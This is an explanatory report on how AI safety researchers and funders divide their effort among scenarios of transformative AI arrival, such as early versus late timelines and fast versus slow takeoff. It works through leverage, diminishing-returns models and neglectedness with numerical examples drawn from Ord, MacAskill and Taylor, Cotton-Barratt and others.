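# Herding of AI safety researchers and funders onto the same high-leverage scenario

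## The argument for working where it matters most

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Its members work in AI companies, non-profit organisations, universities and governments, and a few large philanthropic funders pay for much of the work outside the companies. Some do technical research, such as studying how to detect deception by an AI system, while others draft regulation, advise officials or train newcomers. The field is small compared with the AI industry, so its members think hard about where to direct people and money. Many decide by asking in which possible future their effort would matter most. This can lead to herding, in which many people prepare for the same future because they share an argument, copy one another or face the same incentives, and other futures get too little attention.

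In this report, a scenario is a description of how advanced AI might arrive and go wrong that is specific enough to plan for. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change civilisation. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord picks this threshold because most plans need to have their effect before it, and later events will probably disrupt those that don't. A person's timelines are their estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, and "short" means within about five years unless a source uses the word differently. AI takeover means that misaligned AI systems seize control from humans. A coup in which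 people seize power with AI's help is a separate danger.

### Planning without a date

Nobody knows when transformative AI will come, and even individual forecasts cover a wide range of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario and a leading advocate of short timelines, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that equals top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. By Ord's account, he still gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years away. The three men use different thresholds, so their dates are not exactly comparable, but none of these forecasts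 is precise enough to provide a deadline.

Waiting for better evidence does not help much either. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only the bluntest responses will be possible. People therefore have to choose their work now, while unsure about the date and other things.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, describes how different the world could look depending on whether AI systems fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first, software improvements drive a rapid rise in capability, and governments have done little to prepare. By 2035, China has a substantial chance of leading, and new companies may have overtaken the present leaders. By 2045,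 the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and AI has been part of ordinary economic life for years. Work that suits one scenario can be a poor fit for another. For example, outreach to high-school students is worth much less in the 2027 scenario, while a detailed plan built from techniques that are ready today is worth most there.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to plan for but less likely to happen. The essay *we need breadth first ai safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for a safety plan Google published in April 2025 to work. If each condition had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43 per cent.

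### Probability times leverage

Leverage is how much good a given effort would do if a particular scenario turned out to be the real one. MacAskill and Taylor use the word in this sense, and they name two inputs to the decision: how probable each scenario is, and how much leverage one would have in it. The rule multiplies the two:

value of preparing for a scenario = probability of the scenario × leverage in it

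Suppose a researcher thinks transformative AI has a 25 per cent chance of arriving within five years and a 75 per cent chance of arriving later. She can choose between a project that would do 4 units of good only if AI came early and one that would do 1 unit only if it came late. The early project has an expected value of 0.25 × 4 = 1 and the late project 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so she should prepare for early arrival even though she thinks late arrival is three times as likely.

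Working on the less likely scenario is the better choice whenever the ratio of its leverage to the other's exceeds the odds against it, which here are three to one. If the early project did only 2 units of good, its expected value would drop to 0.5 and the late project would be better. With leverages of 4 and 1, the early project is better for anyone who gives early arrival more than a 20 per cent chance. People with widely different beliefs about timelines can therefore make the same choice. A colleague at 22 per cent and another at 60 per cent would both join the first researcher.

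Most real projects do some good in several scenarios, so one has to add up the products across all of them. This can favour the early project further. MacAskill and Taylor point out that direct work aimed at short timelines builds a community of researchers who could turn to other problems if AI came later. They also warn that some work for long timelines has to start early to succeed at all.

MacAskill and Taylor estimate the leverage of work against AI takeover by multiplying the reduction in risk that a person could achieve by the value of the future that this would save. Comparing only the reductions in risk is therefore not enough to show which scenario offers more leverage. They estimate that a future without takeover would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more on 2035 timelines than on 2027 timelines, mainly because a handful of people are more likely to end up with most of the power if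 AI arrives very early. At the upper end of that estimate, a person who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario for the earlier one to offer more leverage. The estimate is rough, and they present their note as a draft for feedback.

### The reasons for short and for long timelines

People in the field have argued about the probability of different timelines far more than about leverage, in the view of Oscar Delaney, a researcher in AI governance. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on* (2026), gathers the main considerations on the neglected side of the question. Four of them favour preparing for short timelines:

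- Fewer people will have had the chance to work on AI safety if AI arrives soon, so each of them contributes more.
- People can foresee the near future better than the distant one, including how companies will build the AI and which countries will hold power.
- Anyone who thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely overall should expect much of the danger to lie in unusually early arrivals, and should go where the fire is.
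- A person who prepares for an early date can change plans if the date passes, while a person who prepared for a late one may have no time to change.

Five favour long timelines:

- Many people in the field are still junior and will have more skill and influence later.
- Some work needs many steps in sequence, as certain international agreements do, or needs years of compounding growth, as movement building does.
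- Campaigners who think the Trump administration unusually unlikely to heed them may do better to plan for a later government.
- Anyone who thinks catastrophe very likely should expect the worlds that escape it to be mostly worlds with long timelines, and may do more good by investing in those.
- The very best futures may be easier to reach with more time to prepare, although autocracies, China above all, may be likelier to lead AI development by then.

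The third reason on the first list and the fourth on the second rest on the same idea but lead to opposite conclusions. The idea is that effort changes the odds most when the outcome is uncertain, and changes them little when success or failure is nearly certain. An optimist thinks the outcome is uncertain mainly if AI comes early, while a pessimist thinks it is uncertain mainly if AI comes late. So two people can accept this idea and agree on timelines but still prepare for different scenarios, because they disagree about how hard the problem is.

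Delaney calls the pessimist's version "playing to your outs". In card games, an out is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, an essay in favour of that attitude, acknowledges that people may plan around "comfortable improbabilities", worlds that are pleasant to prepare for but unlikely to exist. Any method that lets people choose which future to assume carries the same risk.

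Delaney puts no numbers on the nine considerations and finds them hard to weigh. He tentatively concludes that the reasons to prioritise short timelines are a bit stronger, and that people should perhaps plan around the date by which they see a 30 per cent chance of AI arriving. For Kokotajlo, that would be about 2028, compared with his median of 2030. Delaney argues that staff at the leading AI companies and in key government posts should lean towards very short timelines, and high-school students towards longer ones, even if they all hold the same beliefs about when AI will arrive.

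### Other scenarios that can draw a crowd

Timelines are the most familiar case, but people have applied the same reasoning to takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would take days to months, and a slow one years or decades. In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that a slow takeoff would alarm the public and bring in perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. They reasoned that extra research now should therefore have its largest effect if takeoff is fast, and they advised researchers to focus on that scenario. They thought the field had already taken this advice, so some convergence on a high-leverage scenario goes back more than a decade.

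They also set a limit on the rule. A researcher doing technical work can reasonably assume a fast takeoff, but a strategist choosing what kind of AI development to encourage cannot, because the strategist's decisions may change how likely a fast takeoff is. The rule multiplies by probabilities it treats as fixed, so it doesn't work for anyone whose work changes those probabilities.

The takeoff speed that safety researchers expect also affects what they should work on. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI risk* argues that in a slow takeoff, many problems of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) will show up first in ordinary commercial systems, and industry will work on them for its own reasons. Today's safety researchers would then do best to anticipate which problems industry will leave unsolved. In a fast takeoff, they would have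 to try to solve the whole problem themselves.

Another scenario is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI about as capable as a human across most tasks, will grow out of today's language models without any fundamentally new idea. This scenario appeals to researchers because they can run experiments on existing systems, whereas work on an unknown successor is largely guesswork. It also tends to be paired with short timelines, because the sooner AGI arrives, the less time another method has to replace the current one. MacAskill and Taylor likewise expect that superintelligence, if it comes very early, will come from the current approach. A person who decides to prepare for 2027 has in practice also decided to prepare for language models, American companies and a fast takeoff.

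In another scenario, a company that takes safety seriously leads the race. *planning for extreme ai risks*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, is a playbook for "Magma", an imagined AI developer that tries to keep extreme risks as low as it can. Such a developer is a natural audience for safety research because it would use the results. Buck Shlegeris, who works at Redwood, worried in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that much safety planning relies on overly optimistic scenarios in which a responsible developer has a substantial lead. He wanted more work, at the margin, on pessimistic scenarios. The herding he saw was onto an optimistic scenario, so herding can happen without a grim forecast.

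### When everyone takes the same advice

The leverage figures in the earlier example, 4 and 1, describe what one more person would add, given the people already working on each scenario. The researcher treated them as fixed. If a hundred others make the same calculation in the same month and all choose the early scenario, later arrivals will add less than 4 units each, because added effort tends to achieve less as a field fills up. Once the figure drops below 3, the late scenario becomes the better choice. Researchers who still use 4 will keep choosing the early scenario, and funders who use it will keep paying for more projects on that scenario.

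Each of these people reasonably asked where one more person would do the most good, and the answer was right for the first to act on it. But the field as a whole also has to decide how many people should work on each scenario, which individuals can't determine by asking only where they would add the most. Ord therefore asks funders, career advisers and movement builders to consider how effort is distributed across the whole portfolio.

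It is unclear whether the field has gone too far. Ord thinks governments and civil society do too little to hedge against early transformative AI, meaning to prepare for it somewhat more than its raw probability would warrant. He thinks the professionals already working on the problem hedge strongly and may even have moved from hedging to betting on early arrival, but he is not sure, because the full portfolio is hard to see. A reader who commented on *Ten people on the inside* had the opposite impression. He had argued for years that AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2028, yet he still saw people plan for the 2030s or later and neglect the near term because it was hard to plan for. Each account is based on one person's observations. Delaney suggests measuring how much of the field's effort goes to each timeline.

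## Why an important scenario may not need one more researcher

Whether the field is too concentrated depends on how much each additional person would add. Delaney's proposed count of the people working on each timeline would not show this by itself, because one scenario may deserve most of the people.

A scenario's importance is its probability multiplied by what is at stake in it, regardless of who already works on it. Its marginal value is the expected good that one more researcher or dollar would do, given current and expected future effort. As a scenario attracts more researchers and funding, its marginal value can fall while its importance stays the same.

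Let w be a scenario's importance and f(x) the progress that x researchers would make in preparing for it. Then:

total value = the sum, over all scenarios, of w × f(x)

marginal value of a scenario = w × f′(x)

Here f′(x) is the slope of f, or the extra progress one more person makes when x people are already working. The product w × f′(x) is the earlier rule of probability times leverage, except that leverage now depends on the number of people.

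When returns diminish, each added researcher achieves less than the one before, and the best division of researchers gives every staffed scenario the same marginal value. If one more person would do more good in one scenario than in another, the field gains by moving someone to the first from the second.

### Dividing 400 researchers

Suppose a field of 400 researchers has two scenarios to prepare for, an early arrival of transformative AI and a late one, and the early scenario is three times as important. Suppose progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, so each doubling of a team brings the same amount of progress. The slope of the logarithm at x is 1/x, so one more researcher on a team of x is worth about 3/x in the early scenario and 1/x in the late one. These values are equal when the early scenario has three times as many people, so the best split is 300 researchers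 on the early scenario and 100 on the late one.

Now suppose that 380 people work on the early scenario and 20 on the late one. One more researcher would add 3/380, or about 0.008, by working on the early scenario and 1/20, or 0.05, by working on the late one. She would do about 6.3 times as much good on the late scenario, although it is only a third as important. This advantage shrinks as people move to the late scenario and disappears once 80 have moved. That is the best split, and it still leaves three-quarters of the field on the early scenario. Moving those 80 people would do as much good as hiring 101 more researchers and dividing them in the old proportions of 19 to 1.

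### How quickly returns diminish

The 300/100 split assumes logarithmic returns. If returns follow a square root instead, a team has to quadruple in size to double its progress. The value of one more researcher then falls more slowly as the team grows, in proportion to 1/√x for a team of x people, and the best split is 360/40.

Both curves belong to a family in which the value of one more researcher is proportional to x^(−η), where η (eta) measures how fast returns diminish. Logarithmic returns have η = 1 and square-root returns have η = 0.5. The essay *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* connects η to the supply of projects. If a funder halves the standard that projects must meet and the amount she can spend doubles, returns are logarithmic. If the amount quadruples, returns follow the square root.

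According to the same essay, Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, used η = 0.375 in 2021 to model the returns to money given through the charity evaluator GiveWell. With that value, the best split of the 400 researchers is almost exactly 380/20, which looked badly lopsided under logarithmic returns. A value used for GiveWell's charities may not apply to AI safety research, but the example shows how much the best split depends on η.

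Some work also needs a minimum number of people before it produces anything. Suppose each scenario needs at least 50 researchers and returns are logarithmic above that. A newcomer to the late team of 20 then adds nothing, and the field does best with all 400 people on the early scenario. Splitting them would be better only if the minimum team were smaller than about 42.

| Returns | Best split (early/late) | At 380/20, value of one more researcher in the late scenario compared with the early one | Extra researchers, hired 19 to 1, who would make up for a 380/20 split |
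|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 300/100 | 6.3 times as much | 101 |
| Square-root | 360/40 | 1.5 times as much | 4 |
| η = 0.375 | 380/20 | about the same | 0 |
| Logarithmic above a minimum team of 50 | 400/0 | nothing | 21 |

Full concentration is also right if returns increase, so that each added researcher achieves more than the one before. Equalising marginal values would then produce the worst split instead of the best. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes increasing returns as more likely within a single organisation than across a whole problem area. If that is right, a neglected scenario may gain more from one well-staffed organisation than from the same number of people working alone.

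### The case for logarithmic returns

Open Philanthropy has said it tends to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. It cites a model from a series of essays by Owen Cotton-Barratt, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. He begins with a single problem, such as proving an open conjecture in mathematics, whose difficulty nobody can guess to within a factor of ten. In his model, researchers gain nothing until their total effort passes an unknown threshold, at which point they solve the problem. He treats each factor of ten within a plausible range as equally likely to contain the threshold.

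Suppose the threshold lies between 100 and 100,000 years of one researcher's work. That range covers three factors of ten, so the chance of success is one-third by 1,000 years of work and two-thirds by 10,000. Every doubling of total effort within the range adds about 10 percentage points. One more year of work therefore adds a tenth as much after 10,000 years of work as it does after 1,000.

Cotton-Barratt gets a similar result for a research field containing many problems. He assumes that their difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude and that hard problems bring no more benefit on average than easy ones. If researchers solve the easiest first, the problems that take about 100 units of effort each yield as much in total as those that take about 10 each, but require ten times the effort. Returns stay close to logarithmic even if researchers cannot tell which problems are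 easy and work on all of them at once. He tested this on a model field of 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last. When total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, the marginal return fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, whereas exactly logarithmic returns would have fallen to a fifth.

Cotton-Barratt also cites evidence from drug development. The United States has approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while the resources spent on finding them grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern. Nicholas Rescher described the same pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries in 1978. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that other causes may explain part of the drug figures, and he offers his "law of logarithmic returns" only as a first approximation.

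The approximation is weakest at the very start and the very end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grows as the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields and as the square root in young ones. AI safety is a young field, so a 360/40 split may be a better guide than 300/100, although the number of first-rate contributors is a rough proxy for progress. Cotton-Barratt also sets aside fields in which one discovery matters far more than any other. Alignment could be such a field, in which case the single-problem model would fit it better.

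That model also shows a mistake in some calls for extra work on a problem. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes people who estimate that a problem such as alignment needs slightly more work than the world will do, and conclude that an extra effort would solve it. Suppose the world will put in 1,000 years of work and the best guess is that alignment needs 1,500. On that guess, another 500 years would solve the problem. But if alignment could really need anywhere from 100 to 100,000 years, the extra work would raise the chance of success by only about 6 percentage points. The work may still be well worth doing, but relying on the best guess overstates its value by a factor of about 17.

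### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People who choose between causes seldom write down w × f′(x). Many of them use three factors instead: importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* explains these in words. Importance is how many individuals an issue affects and how deeply, neglectedness is how little attention others give it, and tractability is whether a funder has clear ways to help bring about significant progress. 80,000 Hours calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", and gives the factors units that allow them to be multiplied:

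good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra person)

The intermediate units cancel, leaving the marginal value. 80,000 Hours used to score solvability qualitatively but later redefined it as the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve. That share might be 1 per cent for a problem where progress is slow and 10 to 100 per cent for an easy one.

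In this notation, importance is w, neglectedness is 1/x and tractability is x × f′(x), the progress from a given percentage increase in staff. As a team grows, tractability stays the same if returns are logarithmic, but rises with square-root returns, which partly offsets the fall in neglectedness.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability differs between problems by only two or three orders of magnitude, while 80,000 Hours' scoring allows eight for importance and six for neglectedness. The argument assumes logarithmic returns, so a problem ten times less tractable than a typical one would need ten doublings of effort, a thousandfold increase, to make the progress that one doubling brings on the typical problem. Few solvable problems seem that hard. Comparisons between problems therefore tend to depend mostly on estimates of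 their importance and of the effort already going into them.

Cotton-Barratt arrived at nearly the same framework unintentionally. He asked what an extra dollar of research is worth on a problem of unknown difficulty and obtained kB/z, where B is the benefit of a solution, z is the total investment so far and k measures tractability. He applies a related formula, which uses annual spending in place of z, to nuclear fusion. He assumes, roughly, that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. One more dollar then yields about $22 of benefit. A field with billions of dollars can therefore still be worth joining if a solution would be valuable enough.

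He assumes for simplicity that other funders do not react, but notes that they could react in either direction. A researcher who moves to the late scenario does more good than the figure of 1/20 suggests if she shows others that the scenario deserves attention, and less if her arrival persuades a funder that it no longer needs support.

A common error in using the framework is to divide what a whole field achieves by the number of people in it. One estimate of the value of a career in AI safety was calculated by dividing the research community's assumed 10 per cent chance of averting disaster by the expected number of researchers. A critic pointed out that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would, so the last person to join adds less than the average. With logarithmic returns counted from the first person on each team, this error grows with the size of the team.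 In the example of the 400 researchers, the average overstates the marginal contribution sixfold in the more crowded early scenario and threefold in the late one.

People can also easily count neglectedness twice. Someone may judge a scenario tractable because hardly anyone has tried it and the easy projects remain, then add a bonus because hardly anyone works on it. In the example, the early scenario has 19 times as many people as the late one. Applying that factor twice would make a researcher look about 120 times as valuable in the late scenario as in the early one, instead of 6.3 times. Someone makes the same mistake if they estimate the leverage of one more person, given who already works on the scenario, and then adjust again for crowding.

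The essay *ITN 201* describes another pitfall in such estimates, which is to pair a broad problem with a narrow count of the effort going into it. Somebody might measure the importance of improving institutions by the value of making all key institutions saner, but count only the few people whose job description is "improving institutional decision-making". An advocate of long timelines could make the same mistake by claiming everything at stake after 2035 and counting only researchers who say they are preparing for that period. The essay recommends defining the problem by the kind of work one is counting. According to the essay, the framework is reliable mainly for narrow, similar problems such as malaria and diabetes. AI scenarios are broad and speculative, so rough scores for them deserve little confidence.

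As *Evaluation frameworks* points out, most people choose between particular projects rather than between causes. An exceptional project in the early scenario can be better than an ordinary one in the late scenario, even with a 380/20 split.

### Who counts as working on a problem

The value of x depends on whom one counts and how good they are. According to 80,000 Hours, the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. If one of the 20 people on the late scenario did the work of 100 median researchers and the other 19 were median, the team's effective size would be 119, and the advantage of joining it would nearly vanish. The comparison by headcount would still hold if both teams had the same mix of talent. The newcomer's own abilities matter too. A researcher who is ten times as productive on early-scenario work as on late-scenario work should choose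 the early scenario, because that difference outweighs the late scenario's 6.3-fold advantage.

Not all alignment researchers work on the central problem either. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* once counted about 300 of them worldwide and argued that barely any were tackling the core difficulties.

People outside a field also contribute to solving its problem without meaning to. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, where most progress probably comes from general biomedical research and little from the small field devoted to ageing. It usually counts only deliberate effort and lowers the problem's solvability score to account for the outside work. Counting the outside work directly, but giving it less weight, should produce roughly the same answer if done consistently.

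People in AI safety have disagreed about how large that discount should be. By one estimate based on headcounts, the dedicated safety community was smaller than a single academic subfield. Some academic AI work overlaps with near-term safety, and some of that overlaps with long-term safety, so the academic contribution looked large even after a discount of about 80 per cent. The estimate's author expected academia to do still more over time and eventually dwarf the dedicated community.

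A critic gave about a 30 per cent chance that this was roughly right. He thought the dedicated community had done something like 70 per cent of the work, weighted by value, because alignment needs focused attention and people pursuing other goals rarely solve its core problems. Another commenter was unsure whether relevant work done without the risk in mind is 10 per cent less useful or 98 per cent less useful. The author agreed that weighting by value would be better than counting people, and later judged that his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound.

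This uncertainty is large enough to change which scenario a newcomer should work on. Suppose 1,000 academics do work that bears on the late scenario. At a discount of 98 per cent, they count as 20 extra researchers, and a newcomer still does about three times as much good working on the late scenario as on the early one. At a discount of 10 per cent, they count as 900, and she does about seven times as much good working on the early scenario as on the late one.

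Several people replied that outside work contributes to almost every cause. Zoology, for instance, does not make animal welfare crowded. Outside help changes a ranking only if one problem gets more of it than another. A practitioner deploying AI in radiology clinics described strong market pressure to make today's systems reliable. If most outside help goes to safety problems in systems like today's, a count of dedicated researchers will understate how crowded the scenarios involving those systems are.

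A count of everyone working on a scenario can also hide a neglected line of research. The neglect does little harm if other research can substitute for the missing work. But a safe outcome may need both alignment and robustness (reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions), for example, and in that case neglecting one limits what work on the other can achieve.

### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

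All these calculations assume that more researchers make more progress. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment, has claimed that alignment researchers do not "stack". He observed that skilled newcomers tend to start their own research directions and do little to speed up anyone else's, so a team four times as large does not finish in a quarter of the time.

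Another alignment researcher gave four replies:

- Some areas do absorb more people. Several groups work on mechanistic interpretability (finding out how a model computes its answers from its internal parts) and on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work humans cannot easily check), and both areas have grown.
- A direction that attracts nobody after years of trying may simply be unproductive.
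- Part of the problem is a habit that people could change. They could form their own view of which agendas are plausible and then defer more to others when they pick one.
- As AI improves, the risks should become clearer and theoretical ideas should turn into experiments, which are easier to divide among many people.

The first reply shows that many people can work in the same area, but growth in the number of groups does not measure progress per person. The researcher also acknowledged that he and Soares disagree about how valuable those areas are. The dispute therefore leaves the shape of f uncertain.

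If Soares is right, the crowded scenario is not necessarily overstaffed. Suppose each researcher independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a solution, and one solution is enough. With 380 people working on the early scenario, there is still a 68 per cent chance that all of them fail, so the next attempt is about two-thirds as useful as the first. One more researcher does about twice as much good in the early scenario as in the late one, and the field should put all 400 people there. If each had a 1 in 100 chance, at least one of the 380 would almost certainly succeed, and the best split would be about 255 people on the early scenario and 145 on the late one.

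If experiments on existing systems are easier to divide among many researchers, a scenario in which transformative AI resembles today's models can use many people before the benefit of adding another falls far. Only a few people may be able to work productively on an unknown successor until somebody finds a way to start. An uneven split of researchers may therefore partly reflect how many people each scenario can use.

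## Whether short timelines should come first

The example of the 400 researchers compared two teams at a single moment and left out how much time each would have for its work. People preparing for an early arrival of transformative AI have only a few years, while preparation for a late arrival can go on for decades. The early scenario can therefore be crowded today and still receive less total work than the late one. This is the strongest reason to think that concentrating on short timelines is not a mistake.

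Counting years of work instead of people reverses the answer in that example. Suppose the early date is 10 years away and the late date 20, and everyone turns to the late scenario if the early date passes. The 380 people on the early scenario do 3,800 researcher-years of work before its deadline. The 20 on the late scenario do only 200 in that decade, but all 400 people add another 4,000 in the next. If returns are logarithmic and the early scenario is three times as important, an extra year of work is worth 3/3,800 on the early scenario and 1/4,200 on the late one. A newcomer would therefore do 3.3 times as much good on the early scenario, whereas counting people suggested 6.3 times as much on the late one.

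This assumes that work done in the second decade is as useful for the late scenario as work done now. If it were only about 27 per cent as useful, the newcomer would do equally well in either place, and 380/20 would be the best split.

### Five hundred people and two dates

Suppose a planner directs the only 500 people who will ever work on the problem, and thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in exactly 10 years or exactly 20. If the planner split them evenly between the two dates for the first decade, the near date would get 2,500 person-years of work and the far date 7,500, because all 500 people would work on the far date throughout the second decade. To give each date 5,000 person-years, the planner has to put everyone on the near date for the first 10 years.

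Equal totals are best here because the two dates are equally likely and returns diminish at the same rate for both. The planner should therefore assign nobody to the far date for a decade, even though it has a 50 per cent chance of being correct.

The result changes if some tasks for the far date must start early. Let p be the chance of the near date, and let k be how useful the second decade's work is for the far date, compared with the same number of people working on it in the first decade. If a share s of the people spend the first decade on the near date, the far date ends up with (1 − s) + k. With logarithmic returns, the marginal values are p/s and (1 − p)/(1 − s + k), and they are equal when:

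s = p × (1 + k), up to a maximum of 1

The near date should receive a share p of all the useful work that would be done, and that share must all come from the first decade. If p is 0.5 and second-decade work is only 40 per cent as useful as first-decade work, the share s of people who should start on the near date is 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. That means 350 people should start on the near date and 150 on the far one.

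| Assumption | People on the near date in the first decade | People on the far date in the first decade |
|---|---|---|
| Second-decade work is fully useful for the far date | 500 | 0 |
| The far date is 15 years away instead of 20 | 375 | 125 |
| Second-decade work is 40 per cent as useful | 350 | 150 |
| Second-decade work is useless | 250 | 250 |
| Second-decade work is fully useful, but the near date has only a 20 per cent chance | 200 | 300 |

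Growth of the field strengthens the case for working on the near date first. If twice as many people worked in the second decade as in the first, everyone should start on the near date as long as its chance was at least one in three.

The calculation also relies on people switching when the near date passes, but forecasters may then see another date close ahead. If AI were equally likely to arrive in 10, 20 or 30 years, the same reasoning would put all 500 people on the nearest date in every decade. That does no harm if late work can always replace early work. But a task that must start 20 years ahead would never begin, because somebody could always reasonably say there would be time for it later.

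### What gains from waiting

Whether work is worth more now or later depends on the kind of work. Ord's 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* examined this for existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ord argued that people are nearsighted about such risks. Someone who spends a decade making AI safer may later find that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk was less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

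In the 500-person example, a tenth would make k 10. Everyone should then start on the near date if it has more than about a 9 per cent chance, because work on the far date can wait until people see the problem more clearly.

Ord also described work that is better done early. Correcting a movement that is heading in the wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens. People who learn a skill early can use it for longer, and money or recruits gained early can bring in more of both. He thought an hour of early movement building could produce a hundred hours of labour later, and that work on growth or direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much as other work.

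That multiplier changes the planner's answer. Suppose each year a person spends recruiting in the first decade adds ten years of work on the far date in the second. If the two dates are equally likely and returns are logarithmic, 275 people should work directly on the near date and 225 should recruit. Putting all 500 on the near date makes sense only if nobody can do much now to enlarge the later effort.

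Ord was least certain about tasks that must be done in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. Examples from business suggested to him that such work needed a head start of at most a couple of years. If AI safety is similar, few tasks need to begin a decade ahead and k is close to 1. But treaties and new research fields may take longer than business projects.

In 2014 he advised spending the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. At the time, the median estimate in a survey of 174 experts was an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he expected most of the danger to be 25 to 35 years away. The same reasoning favours direct work today for someone who now expects AI within five years, though recruitment and training still look better for someone who expects it in 2045.

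### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, took up Ord's question and added uncertainty about the deadline. Many people will be in a position to reduce risks that come late, he pointed out, but only people working today can reduce risks that come early. He compared safety work for roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work for AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"). His first model measures the direct value of a little extra work:

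value of soon work ÷ value of later work = A × B × C

- A is the probability that AI comes soon divided by the probability that it comes later.
- B is the relevance of today's work if AI comes soon divided by its relevance if AI comes later.
- C is the total work the later problem would receive by its deadline divided by the total the soon problem would receive by its own.

The last ratio has the later problem in the numerator because returns are roughly logarithmic, so extra work is worth less on a problem that will get more work overall. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22 for A, 1.5 for B and 10 for C, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on the scenario where AI comes soon was about three times as valuable, even though AI was less than a quarter as likely to come soon as later.

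Cotton-Barratt knew that this model ignored any effect of present work on the amount of future work. In his second model, work on each problem grows exponentially, and a 1 per cent increase in the total so far makes every later total 1 per cent higher. With logarithmic returns, that increase is worth the same whenever the deadline falls, so the advantage of a short deadline disappears. The ratio of work already done on the two problems replaces C, and the median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the later problem comes out about one and a half times as valuable.

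He designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded firmly that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and more tentatively that the field should do more to prepare for early arrival. The inputs were too uncertain to support much stronger conclusions. Estimates of C alone ranged from 1.4 to 30. Combining the lowest estimate of each input makes later work about eight times as valuable as soon work, while the highest estimates make soon work about 150 times as valuable as later work.

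The two models also differ greatly in how much weight they give to crowding today. Ord currently puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years at about one in five, which makes A equal to 0.25. If B is still 1.5, the first model gives work for early arrival more direct value as long as the later problem will eventually receive more than about 2.7 times as much work. But if the field has already done twice as much work for early arrival as for late, the second model makes work for late arrival eight times as valuable as work for early arrival. Crowding on short timelines is therefore a much stronger objection to recruiting more people to work on them than to doing direct research on them.

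Cotton-Barratt wrote when few people expected AI soon. He thought people might neglect the early scenario because they hate to look silly, and few would spend 20 years on something that would probably seem a waste of time afterwards. He also saw a bias in the other direction, since people like problems that are close and concrete, but he judged it weaker than the fear of looking silly. That may no longer hold in a field where many people expect AI soon, since a colleague who prepares for 2045 could now look out of touch.

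### The value of the future that is saved

Both of Cotton-Barratt's models treat an averted catastrophe as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. MacAskill and Taylor dropped that assumption in their Forethought note by counting the value of the future saved as well as the reduction in takeover risk. They call the product of the two takeover impact, and they distinguish it from a second kind:

trajectory impact = improvement in a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

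Improving the future in other ways, for example by preventing a coup, is therefore worth more if takeover is unlikely.

To compare the value of a future without takeover, MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance of passing four hurdles on the way to a near-best future. Each estimate assumes that the world has passed the earlier hurdles.

| Hurdle | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
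|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly everything: avoided | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics: avoided | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They reflect well and reach good compromises | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| All four | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

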